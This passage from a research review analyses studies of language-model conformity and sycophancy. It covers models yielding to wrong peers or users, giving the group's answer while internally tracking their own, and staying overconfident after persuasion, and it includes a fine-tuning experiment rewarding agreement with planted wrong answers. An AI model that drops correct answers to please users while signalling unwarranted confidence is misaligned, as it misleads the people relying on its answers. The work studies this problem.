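| Shown | Opposing | +8.6 | +0.7 | −25.0 |

All three models overreacted to opposing advice when they couldn't see their first answer. The ratio of actual to ideal change was 3.40 for the larger Gemma and 2.44 for GPT-4o, compared with 1.26 and 1.08 for supporting advice. GPT-4o's ratio is harder to interpret because its final confidence was 15 points too low even without advice, so the wording of the second prompt may account for about half of GPT-4o's 31-point shortfall.

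Gemma 3 27B gives too much weight to both the adviser and its own earlier answer. These errors happen to cancel out when it sees both its own answer and opposing advice, so it looks almost ideal, at +0.7. They don't cancel out in GPT-4o, which changed its answer in 84% of trials with opposing advice even when it could see its earlier answer, compared with 88% when it could not.

After opposing advice, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview also changed its answer less often when its first answer was shown (36% of trials) than when it was hidden (82%). The researchers could not measure its confidence because OpenAI does not supply its token probabilities. A small DeepSeek model failed to follow advice, changing its answer more often when the adviser agreed than when the adviser disagreed.

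In a human-AI team, the same opinion can therefore have very different effects depending on whether the model sees its own earlier answer. The model sees its earlier diagnosis if a doctor objects within an ongoing chat, but not if software sends the doctor's opinion and the patient's file as a new request. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, found an even larger difference with factual questions. When three simulated peers all gave the same wrong answer, Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, adopted it on 8% of questions if it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% if it couldn't.

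### Who gives the advice

Kumaran and colleagues told the models how accurate the adviser was. Without such a figure, a model can judge the adviser only by its description. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them that up to nine friends, domain experts or other language models had given a particular answer. That answer was right half the time. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine sources had endorsed it.

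| Task | Nine experts | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Advice from friends influenced the models about as much as advice from other models. That influence was small on reading comprehension, because the models got only 10% to 12% of the questions wrong without advice.

Bajaj and Tiganj also measured token probabilities in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the reading questions. Nine mistaken experts moved its log-odds towards their answer by 7.97, nine other models by 3.70 and nine friends by 2.31. An ideal reasoner would move by the same amounts if the nine advisers were independent and had accuracies of 71%, 60% and 56% respectively. None of these accuracies is unreasonable, although raw token probabilities are often too extreme, which would exaggerate the shifts. Experts usually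 know more than friends, so a larger shift towards experts is contamination only if it exceeds what their extra knowledge justifies.

In a second experiment, a person and another language model gave opposite answers. The four models seldom changed their own answer, but when they did, they moved towards the person in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the task, if the person was an expert, and in only 28% to 40% if the person was a friend. Labelling a source "human" therefore didn't by itself give it more influence. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) also found that nine models gave human and AI advisers almost identical weight in medical, legal and investment tasks where the prompt described both as equally accurate.

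Some labels change a model's answers even though they give no information about reliability. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) had 12 open models answer questions after seven peers had all given the same wrong answer. Without labels, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' in 13.3% of trials. The researchers then told each model which group it belonged to and labelled the peers as members of the same group or a different one.

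| Groups | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue" and "Green" | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The colours were arbitrary, so an ideal reasoner would have ignored them, yet the models followed peers of their own colour about four times as often as peers of the other colour. The drop for human peers, from 13.3% to 11.8%, could be due to chance, unlike the drops for other outsiders. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training rewards deference to people, or that the models had assumed unlabelled participants were human.

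Asking the models to reason step by step halved the rate for unlabelled peers, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects. In the answer-only tests, the models adopted a wrong majority's answer in 19.6% of trials when the peers were labelled "safety-aligned" and in 6.2% when they were described as not safety-aligned, although being safe does not make a peer better at science or logic questions.

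Peers' job titles matter less. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, gave four small open models 2,500 multiple-choice questions, followed by the answers of six simulated peers. When the peers were split, adding a title such as "team leader" to one of them raised the share of correct answers that the models abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6%. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, the models switched to the answer those peers endorsed about 30 percentage points more often, whether or not it was right. But the untitled peers always gave the opposing answer, so each additional titled peer also added a vote for the endorsed answer, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the titles from that of the extra votes.

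### How many others agree

Most experiments on group size build on those the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. Participants judged which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants repeated that answer about a third of the time, although the right one was obvious.

On harder questions, a model can be right to follow a unanimous group. If four independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, all contradict a model that is 80% sure on a two-option question, its confidence in its original answer should fall to 12%. The share of answers that a model changes to match a group therefore measures how much the group influences it, not whether that influence is harmful.

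Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured this share in 23 open models. They gave each model the questions it had answered correctly alone, this time with wrong answers from peers. The questions came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge; GPQA, a set of hard science questions; and SimpleQA, whose questions had no answer options in this experiment.

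| What the peers said | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most gave it, but one gave the right answer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four gave it, without comment | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All gave it, with great certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All gave it, with a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

A larger group had more influence, but four peers had far less than four times the influence of one. Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses, which there is little reason to keep. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked only at answers that had not changed in response to a single wrong peer. Four peers still changed 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

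A single dissenter reduced the group's influence in these experiments, as in Asch's. Soffer and colleagues found no such reduction when they divided the peers into groups. A correct peer from the same group as the wrong majority made no difference. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the correct peer belonged to the other, the models followed the majority 21.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% when there was no dissenter.

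The newest models also follow groups. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model first filled the gap in a sentence 100 times to measure how often it chose each word. It then chose between options, both alone and after the other participants had all picked a word that it had chosen less often.

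When the word was one the model sometimes wrote anyway, seeing one participant give it raised its share of the model's answers by 22 percentage points on average, and seeing ten give it raised the share by 49. Nearly all the increase came with the first five participants. The effect of ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These sentences often have several acceptable endings, so the shifts aren't necessarily errors, but they show that current models' answers still depend heavily on what others have said.

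Levelling off is reasonable if the participants influence each other or share the same sources, because each additional participant then adds less new evidence. But it isn't universal. In Ni and Zou's experiments, a small Gemma model gave in to three wrong peers on 25% of questions and to five on 8%.

### Why wrong peers do more harm than correct peers do good

Qu and colleagues found that, on average, wrong peers influenced models more than correct peers did. Correct peers should have more influence if models weigh advice well, because a model with good discrimination is less confident when it is wrong and so should be easier to correct than to mislead. The study compared unanimous groups of six peers with a mixed group in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong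 and of initially wrong answers that became correct.

| Model | Correct answers lost: mixed peers | Correct answers lost: all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected: mixed peers | Wrong answers corrected: all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
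| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Models lost another 47.3% of their correct answers when their peers were unanimously wrong rather than mixed, but fixed only another 18.8% of their wrong answers when their peers were unanimously correct. Qu and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The peers gave answers without reasons, which may be enough to make a model doubt a correct answer but not enough to help it solve a problem it has already failed. The questions a model gets wrong alone are also generally harder.

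The gap is also partly due to the baseline, a mixed group in which the right answer already had three votes and no wrong answer had more than one. Compared with that group, six correct peers add three votes for the right answer, while six wrong peers remove all three and give one wrong answer at least five more. Qwen2.5 gained 43 points from correct peers and lost 91 to wrong ones relative to the mixed group, even though it followed unanimous groups more than 95% of the time whether they were right or wrong. For the other three models, wrong peers had more influence than correct ones even without the comparison to the mixed group, so the baseline does not explain the whole gap.

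Across 23 models, Hussain and Nielbo also found that the more accurate a model was alone, the more of its correct answers it kept under pressure from wrong peers, but the less often it accepted corrections from correct peers. Resisting bad advice therefore doesn't prove that a model can tell good advice from bad.

Seeing peers' wrong answers also makes a model's errors more like theirs. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, 57% of initially wrong answers changed to it. This violates the assumption, used when summing log-odds, that errors are unrelated.

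### Evidence or social pressure

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people follow a group. People may treat others' answers as evidence about what is true (informational influence), or they may go along to gain approval or avoid conflict (normative influence). A language model has no standing in a group to protect, but its training could still have taught it to act as if it did. The distinction matters because a model's confidence should change in proportion to the strength of the evidence, and social pressure has no fixed relation to the truth.

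*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* tested the informational account by stating all the evidence in the prompt. In a medical task, for example, the model received one symptom that pointed to the right diagnosis two thirds of the time and the opinions of up to three equally reliable clinicians. The researchers estimated how much weight the models gave each source in log-odds, where the ideal weight is 1. We can use these weights to calculate how accurate the advisers would have to be to justify them.

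| Task | Stated accuracy of each source | Weight of the model's own clue | Weight of an adviser | Accuracy that would justify the adviser's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 58% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 65% |

The models' stated confidence rose steadily as the evidence grew stronger and stayed fairly close to the correct probability. When the probability of one diagnosis was 80%, for instance, their confidence averaged 77%. This supports the informational account. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* interprets the high weight given to advisers in the legal task as a shift towards normative influence under uncertainty. Expressed as a probability, however, the excess weight is only three percentage points per adviser. The models may have adjusted too little to the stated accuracies, treating weak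 advisers as somewhat better than they were and strong ones as somewhat worse. That would not explain why, in the legal task, they gave less weight to their own clue than to an equally reliable adviser.

These models mostly gave advisers too little weight, whereas Gemma and GPT-4o gave opposing advice far too much, so language models do not always overreact to disagreement. Differences between the tasks could explain the contrast. In the medical, legal and investment tasks, the models reasoned step by step and were given every probability. In the latitude task, the models answered immediately and relied on their own knowledge.

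The sentence-completion experiment also supports the informational account. When ten participants chose a word far in meaning from the model's own, that word's share didn't rise. An ideal reasoner would behave similarly, because evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises a probability of 30% to 79% but a probability of 0.1% to only 0.9%. If the models had been going along with the group regardless of its answer, these distant words should have gained share too.

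Hussain and Nielbo likewise found that models yielded most on the subjects where they were least accurate. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, the correlation between accuracy and yielding was −0.92, while model size made no difference. This is weaker evidence for the informational account, because someone who wants to please the group would also yield more readily when unsure. Peers who gave a reason were slightly more persuasive than those who didn't, which fits the informational account. Peers who professed certainty were less persuasive, although a confident adviser is normally more likely to be right.

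Questions with no right answer give the clearest sign of social compliance. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote on whether a room should display a banana or an apple. They assigned each model a private preference and told it that other group members preferred the other fruit. Four of the six models followed the others more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 barely responded to a public ballot but often followed the others when told the vote would count towards its performance review.

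Neither a public ballot nor a performance review is evidence about which fruit is better, so informational influence can't explain these differences. However, the prompt cast the model as an employee in a meeting, so it may have been role-playing. The results also don't show how strong the effect would be on a medical question with a correct answer.

Bito and colleagues also compared how the public ballot and better-informed peers changed a Llama model's internal activations. The two changes pointed in different directions in the early layers. This may mean that the model processes social pressure and information differently, but the prompts were also worded differently, which would change the activations on its own.

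People sometimes agree in public while privately keeping their opinion. Ni and Zou looked for something similar in models, using questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to work out that the country is Spain. Simulated peers all answered "Rome". When the model also answered "Rome", Ni and Zou checked whether "Spain" was still present in its activations. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words the model is disposed to produce.

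When models had given in, the original country or other intermediate step appeared among the top 100 words more often than an unrelated one. The difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, based on only about 50 cases, and 22 and 24 points for two other models. For Llama 3.1 8B it was only 3 points, but it rose to 25 when the prompt hid the model's earlier answer.

A model can thus state the group's answer while still computing a step towards its own. Computing "Spain" doesn't show that the model privately believes "Madrid". It may work out "Spain" simply because the question mentions the Sagrada Familia, and Ni and Zou also found traces of the step behind the peers' answer. Strengthening the step towards the model's original answer restored that answer in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma.

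Models' stated confidence is another hint that their answers can change without a matching change in certainty. Qu and colleagues found that models were slightly less confident after following a unanimous group of six peers than after changing their answer in response to a mixed group. An ideal reasoner should be more confident in its new answer when all six peers endorse it than when only some do. These were small models rating their own confidence from 1 to 10, so the ratings may not mean much.

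Neither account explains all of these results. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models too deferential, but they note that simple deference should inflate the weight of supporting advice as much as that of opposing advice, which didn't happen. Models respond to the strength of evidence, but also to group colours, public ballots and being shown their own earlier answer, none of which is relevant to the question. If advice always had the same weight, a team could subtract the human's influence from a model's confidence after it sees the human's opinion. Because the weight changes with such details of the prompt, a correction fitted to one way of presenting that opinion may fail with another.

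## Whether confidence stays calibrated when a user suggests an answer or objects

A model can give in to its user and still be well calibrated. Suppose it is right 60% of the time when it answers alone, with an average confidence of 60%, and users' wrong suggestions reduce its accuracy to 20%. If its confidence also falls to 20%, its answers are much worse, but a partner who sees its confidence knows not to rely on them. If its confidence stays at 60%, the partner gets no warning. Studies differ on which of these happens, and much of the difference comes from how they measured calibration.

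### Suggestions from users who are right or wrong

Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) were the first to study how a model's confidence responds to sycophancy, its tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*. They tested five open models on two kinds of task. One was to answer 3,900 questions on logic and academic subjects. The other was to read the start of 800 conversations, such as one between two campers dividing up supplies, and predict how each would end.

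Some prompts contained only the question. In others, the user suggested an answer and sometimes claimed to be about 20% or 80% sure of it. Each question appeared once with the correct answer suggested and once with a random wrong one. The table shows the models' accuracy when the user did not say how sure they were.

| Task | Model | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
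| Forecasting | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 16.6% | 93.1% |
| Forecasting | Mistral 7B | 50.6% | 11.4% | 92.4% |
| Forecasting | Mixtral 8x22B | 57.6% | 19.1% | 86.5% |
| Forecasting | Qwen2 72B | 55.3% | 34.3% | 73.3% |
| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.2% | 41.8% | 78.1% |
| Questions | Mixtral 8x22B | 55.0% | 48.2% | 85.1% |
| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | 59.2% | 39.4% | 89.4% |

How sure the user claimed to be made little difference to the models' accuracy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a forecasting question and claimed to be 20% sure of it, the four models' accuracy fell by 17 to 48 points, at most three points less than when the user claimed to be 80% sure. An ideal reasoner would have become more accurate, because the questions had two possible answers and a calibrated user who is 20% sure of one is giving evidence for the other. Only 1.5% of the explanations that Sicilia and colleagues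 examined mentioned the user's suggestion, so the models' written reasoning rarely revealed its influence.

To measure confidence, they took either the model's own rating from 1 to 10 or its token probability. They converted this signal, z, into a probability p that the answer was correct, using a method called Platt scaling:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha z+\beta$$

α and β are the values that best fit a set of answers already marked right or wrong. A higher β raises all the probabilities, and a higher α spreads them further apart.

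In forecasting, Brier scores were lower (better) with suggestions than without, whatever share of the suggestions was correct. On the academic questions, they were either better or almost unchanged. Sicilia and colleagues concluded that confidence estimates are generally robust to suggestions and could warn users about errors caused by sycophancy.

### Why the lower Brier scores are weak reassurance

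A Brier score can improve simply because a model becomes wrong nearly all the time. If a model's accuracy is μ and someone reports the same probability c for every answer, the expected Brier score is

$$\mu(1-\mu)+(c-\mu)^2$$

The first term is 0.25 when half the answers are right but only 0.16 when a fifth or four fifths are. In an appendix, Sicilia and colleagues attribute the lower scores they found to this effect, because sycophantic models copy the user, which makes their answers more uniformly right or wrong.

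The way they applied Platt scaling also matters, because they fitted one pair of α and β to answers with and without suggestions together, and fitted a new pair whenever they changed the share of correct suggestions. The table helps check how much of the improvement this would produce by itself. It compares the Brier scores for token probability in the forecasting task with those of a constant forecast, which ignores the model's confidence and always reports the average accuracy of all the answers, half with suggestions and half without.

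| Correct suggestions | Accuracy with suggestions | Token probability: without → with suggestions | Constant forecast: without → with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.286 → 0.186 | 0.278 → 0.194 |
| 25% | 37% | 0.262 → 0.238 | 0.256 → 0.242 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.256 → 0.219 | 0.251 → 0.215 |
| 100% | 86% | 0.276 → 0.142 | 0.268 → 0.140 |

The constant forecast's Brier score improves by nearly as much as that of the models' confidence, although the forecast contains no information about any particular answer. It is also badly calibrated. When every suggestion is wrong, it gives each answer a 38% chance of being correct, but the models are right 56% of the time without suggestions and 20% with them. A Brier score can therefore fall by almost a third even when confidence is 18 points too high.

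The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the confidence estimates with the average accuracy μ:

$$\mathrm{BSS}=1-\frac{\sum_i(\hat{p}_i-y_i)^2}{\sum_i(\mu-y_i)^2}$$

A skill of 100% is perfect, and a skill of zero is no better than always reporting the average. For forecasting, the skill of the scaled token probabilities was between −0.2% and 1.4%, depending on the share of correct suggestions, so there was almost no information for the suggestions to reduce. On the academic questions, the skill was 6.5% when all the suggestions were wrong and 2.0% when all were right. Sicilia and colleagues did better with a method that corrects separately for each type of user message.

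Refitting also requires a team to know how often its users are right. The forecasting models' average accuracy after the same kind of suggestion ranged from 20% to 86%, depending on the users. If an expert and a novice send the same message, the model cannot tell them apart, so its confidence cannot be calibrated for both. For example, if a hospital fitted the scaling while specialists were using the system, the model's confidence would probably be too high once trainees started using it.

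### Overconfidence after persuasion

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured calibration error directly in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* and found that it clearly rose after attempts to persuade the model. They asked a model a question, replied to its answer with a persuasive message picked at random from a list, and measured the model's confidence in its next answer. The table shows the expected calibration error of token confidence, calculated as a geometric mean, before and after the message. The three datasets contain trivia, science questions and questions that people typed into Google.

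| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 → 0.264 | 0.073 → 0.216 | 0.241 → 0.350 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.241 → 0.334 | 0.121 → 0.242 | 0.341 → 0.495 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.102 → 0.155 | 0.150 → 0.211 | 0.224 → 0.262 |

On TriviaQA, the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy grew from 6 to 26 points, shifting towards overconfidence. Far more of its answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and its confidence didn't fall to match. Even with Platt scaling, the error on this dataset rose from 0.129 to 0.264.

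Averaged over the three datasets, Llama's answer changed from right to wrong in 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose. A partner who took the rise as a sign that the model had found better reasons for its answer would have been misled in those conversations.

Gemma 2's calibration error rose less, by 2.9 points averaged over several ways of measuring confidence, compared with about 10 for each of the other two models. It also kept most of its correct answers when Qu and colleagues placed it among mistaken peers, so its accuracy may have fallen less. But in the experiments by Sicilia and colleagues, wrong suggestions lowered its accuracy on the academic questions by 20 points, a larger drop than for either of the other two models.

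To find the source of the excess confidence, Zhang and colleagues also calculated the probability of Llama's later answers given only the original question. The calibration error was then 0.081 for the later answers, compared with 0.076 for the first answers. The later answers were therefore no harder to assess than the first ones, and the text of the conversation had inflated their probabilities.

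That text contained both a persuasive message and the model's own earlier answer. Kim and Kang found that wording alone can also change token probabilities, so measuring how much of the overconfidence comes from social pressure requires conversations in which the user replies without trying to persuade.

### Separating an objection from a suggested answer

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) included such replies in its experiments, which separated the user's attitude (asking again, agreeing or objecting) from any answer the user supplied. Qwen2.5 7B first answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly. The table shows how its answers changed after different replies to the same first answers.

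| User's reply | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 |
| Objects without offering an answer | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Tran concludes that the model responds to the answer the user supplies and that the user's attitude hardly matters, but an objection alone did nearly as much harm as a wrong suggestion. When the user objected without offering another answer, the model abandoned 60% of its right answers and accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%. The conclusion does hold for corrections. When the user simply stated the right answer, 57 wrong answers became right, and adding an objection raised this only to 65.

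The model was also poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. A plain statement of the right answer corrected 70% of its errors, and a plain statement of a wrong answer replaced 65% of its right answers. Combining the wrong answer with an objection was less persuasive than stating it plainly. (Most of the right answers apparently lost after the user supplied the correct one are errors of the automatic scoring.)

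Other models also corrected many more errors when given the right answer than when asked again. In each of 12 combinations of model and dataset, with 200 questions per combination, models corrected between 48 and 116 errors after an objection that included the right answer, and no more than 11 after a request to answer again. The main version of that request told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, which may have discouraged corrections. But when the request was only "Again, briefly", Qwen corrected just four errors.

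Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, was better at distinguishing right suggestions from wrong ones. When users objected to its trivia answers, it corrected 50 errors if the user gave the right answer and lost only eight right answers if the user gave a wrong one. So even a fairly small model can avoid following suggestions indiscriminately.

Providing the answer in a retrieved sentence corrected far more errors than repeatedly asking a model to reconsider. Tran repeatedly asked Qwen to reconsider its 81 errors, and by the tenth turn of the conversation it had corrected three. Starting a new chat corrected none. In a test on four models, Tran inserted a sentence retrieved from documents about the question. The models corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors when the sentence contained the answer, and 2% to 12% when it did not. Sentences without the answer also reduced accuracy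 on questions the models had previously got right, from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

### One conversation, four confidence signals

Tran measured confidence in four ways during the same conversations: verbal confidence, token probability, P(True) and a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Tran trained the classifier to distinguish right from wrong first answers and left it unchanged after that. The table shows the average change in each signal after the user's reply, on a scale from 0 to 1.

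| User's reply | Verbal confidence | Token probability | Activation classifier | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and states the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Token probability rose by 0.14 when the user only asked again, although accuracy fell slightly. A model assigns higher probability to words it has just written, so some of the overconfidence that Zhang and colleagues measured may have come from repetition. But persuasion adds to the overconfidence. When the user objected and stated a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 15 points while token probability still rose slightly.

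Both studies tested Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA questions before and after persuasion, so their calibration errors can be compared. The last column shows AUROC from Tran's study.

| Signal | Calibration error: Zhang and colleagues | Calibration error: Tran | AUROC: Tran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.436 → 0.582 | 0.497 → 0.375 | 0.564 → 0.729 |
| Token probability | 0.241 → 0.334 | 0.230 → 0.411 | 0.852 → 0.630 |
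| P(True) | 0.314 → 0.383 | 0.220 → 0.203 | 0.852 → 0.862 |
| Activation classifier | Not measured | 0.118 → 0.260 | 0.848 → 0.649 |

In both studies, persuasion harmed the calibration of token probability, but the results for verbal confidence and P(True) conflicted. The studies used different prompts and persuasive messages, so the results for those two signals may depend on details of wording that neither study isolated.

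Even the apparent improvement in verbal confidence is doubtful. In Tran's data, the model was right 59% of the time before persuasion, with an average confidence of 28%. Afterwards it was right 44% of the time, with an average confidence of 10%. The gap between accuracy and average confidence therefore grew from 31 to 34 points, while the calibration error, which averages the gaps within confidence bins, fell. Verbal confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it had barely done so before persuasion.

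P(True) was the most reliable confidence measure in this test. When the model switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average. The model adopted answers that it judged false when asked about them separately. A team with access to this signal could have identified many of the answers the model had changed only under pressure.

When the user asked again, the activation classifier's estimate instead rose by 0.38 on the wrong answers that the model kept. It still rose by 0.32 when Tran tested the classifier on questions outside its training data. Tran interprets the classifier as tracking whether the model keeps its answer, much as Kumaran had found for verbal confidence. On questions outside the training data, this result held for Qwen2.5 7B and, more weakly, for Llama 3 8B, but not for four other models.

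These comparisons of calibration error were exploratory and cover one model, one type of message and 195 questions. Before collecting the data, Tran predicted that verbal confidence would rise under persuasion, but it fell. Other models behaved differently. For example, Phi-4's verbal confidence rose after all four replies. The most general result is that the signals disagree, so a calibration study of one signal provides little evidence about the others.

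### Drift without a user's opinion

Longer conversations can change a model's confidence even if the user adds no information. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* tested this with guessing games in which a model gradually received clues about a city or object. At one point, the researchers replaced a clue with an exchange that only confirmed that the hint was valid.

In the city game, this empty exchange raised P(True) from 74% to 85% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 67% for Qwen2.5 72B. In the object game, it lowered P(True) for Qwen2.5 7B from 81% to 68%. Confidence changed significantly after the empty exchange in 18 of 40 combinations of model, game and confidence measure, compared with 27 after a real clue. Presenting the same clues as a summary instead of a conversation barely affected accuracy, but it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's P(True) in the city game from 81%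 to 52%.

The model's own earlier answers may contribute to such drift, since Kumaran and colleagues found that models become more confident in an answer displayed as their own. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) tested more recent models for a similar effect by asking them four times to elaborate on an answer, using neutral prompts such as a request to explain their reasoning. By the fifth turn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had fallen by an average of 3.2 points. GPT-5.2's had risen by 0.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.1, but neither rise was statistically significant.

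This is weak evidence. Each model answered only 15 questions in these conversations, and nearly all of Claude's decline came from five questions with no single correct answer. The calibration errors are even less reliable. GPT-5.2's error jumped from 0.059 on the fourth turn to 0.629 on the fifth. In a control condition, Harshavardhan put the same questions to Gemini in five new conversations, and its error fell from 0.327 in the first to 0.005 in the second. Gemini could not have learned anything between conversations, so the drop must come from the way the study measured accuracy or confidence.

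### Training a model to agree

Users can affect a model's confidence within a conversation, but training that rewards agreement might also damage its calibration permanently. Sahoo (2026) tested this in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, +0.2 for hedging and −1 for contradicting it, plus up to 0.5 for words that expressed certainty.

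Sahoo then tested token confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for a version trained on correct answers to trivia questions and 0.103 for the version trained to agree. The difference from the original model was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so these results do not show the collapse described in the paper's title.

The results don't rule out an effect either. The training was short, and before it began, the model corrected the planted answer in two of the three examples that Sahoo inspected. More importantly for a team, the test questions contained no user suggestions, so Sahoo measured only whether learning to agree harmed the model's calibration when it answered alone. A model could pass this test and still become badly overconfident when a user offers an opinion.

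### What rates of changed answers leave out

Many studies of sycophancy do not measure confidence. They report a flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after a user pushes back. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show how much a flip rate can leave out. They tested 11 commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, by replaying the same short conversations with and without one line from the user, about 760,000 times in all. They then measured the difference in how often the answer changed.

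In one set of tests, the models judged whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly. The table shows the percentage-point increase in how often four models changed their verdict when the user either stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently or mildly questioned the verdict without giving an opinion.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User questions the verdict |
|---|---|---|
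| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

GPT-5 mini would rank as far more sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a benchmark that used only opposing opinions, but as less sycophantic on one that used only questions. Across ten of the models, the average correlation between the two kinds of ranking was −0.01. Tran's distinction between objections and suggested answers therefore matters for large commercial models too.

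The flip rate also depends on the cases chosen. Huang and Zhang asked each model for its verdict 21 times to measure how evenly its answers split. On the ten stories where Claude Sonnet 5's answers split most evenly, an opposing opinion raised the rate at which its verdict changed by 92 percentage points. An ideal reasoner would also change its mind most often where it was least sure. But an opposing opinion also raised Claude's rate by 17.5 points on stories where all 21 answers had agreed.

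Moral questions have no agreed right answer, so Huang and Zhang also gave six models arithmetic problems, where they could tell corrections from errors. After the user stated the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. It usually redid the calculation. Its replies showed working 15% of the time without pressure and 70% to 91% of the time under most of the polite challenges. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with working reached the right answer.

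Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. When it replied to an opposing opinion without writing out its reasoning, it changed its answer 98% of the time. Measuring only how often a model changes its answer would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's tendency to give up right answers, even though a partner should welcome Sonnet's changes and distrust Haiku's.

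Pushback also made the models more likely to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions, whether they were asked if an action was wrong or if it was acceptable. On the arithmetic problems, this shift averaged 13.5 points after an opposing opinion. If the same bias affects P(True), which offers a choice between "True" and "False", part of the drop that Tran measured under persuasion may reflect a general tendency to reject rather than a judgement about the answer.

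A flip rate doesn't show whether the model reported low confidence in its new answer, which would signal a possible error to its partner. Two models may each abandon 30% of their correct answers, one with 40% confidence in the new answers and the other with 90%. Under the maximum-confidence rule, only the second model's new answers would regularly override its partner's.

### Evidence from current models

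Most of the calibration results under pressure come from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are far less capable than today's leading models. Good calibration when a leading model answers alone doesn't show that it would stay calibrated under pressure. For example, ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, but no one suggested answers to the model in that test.

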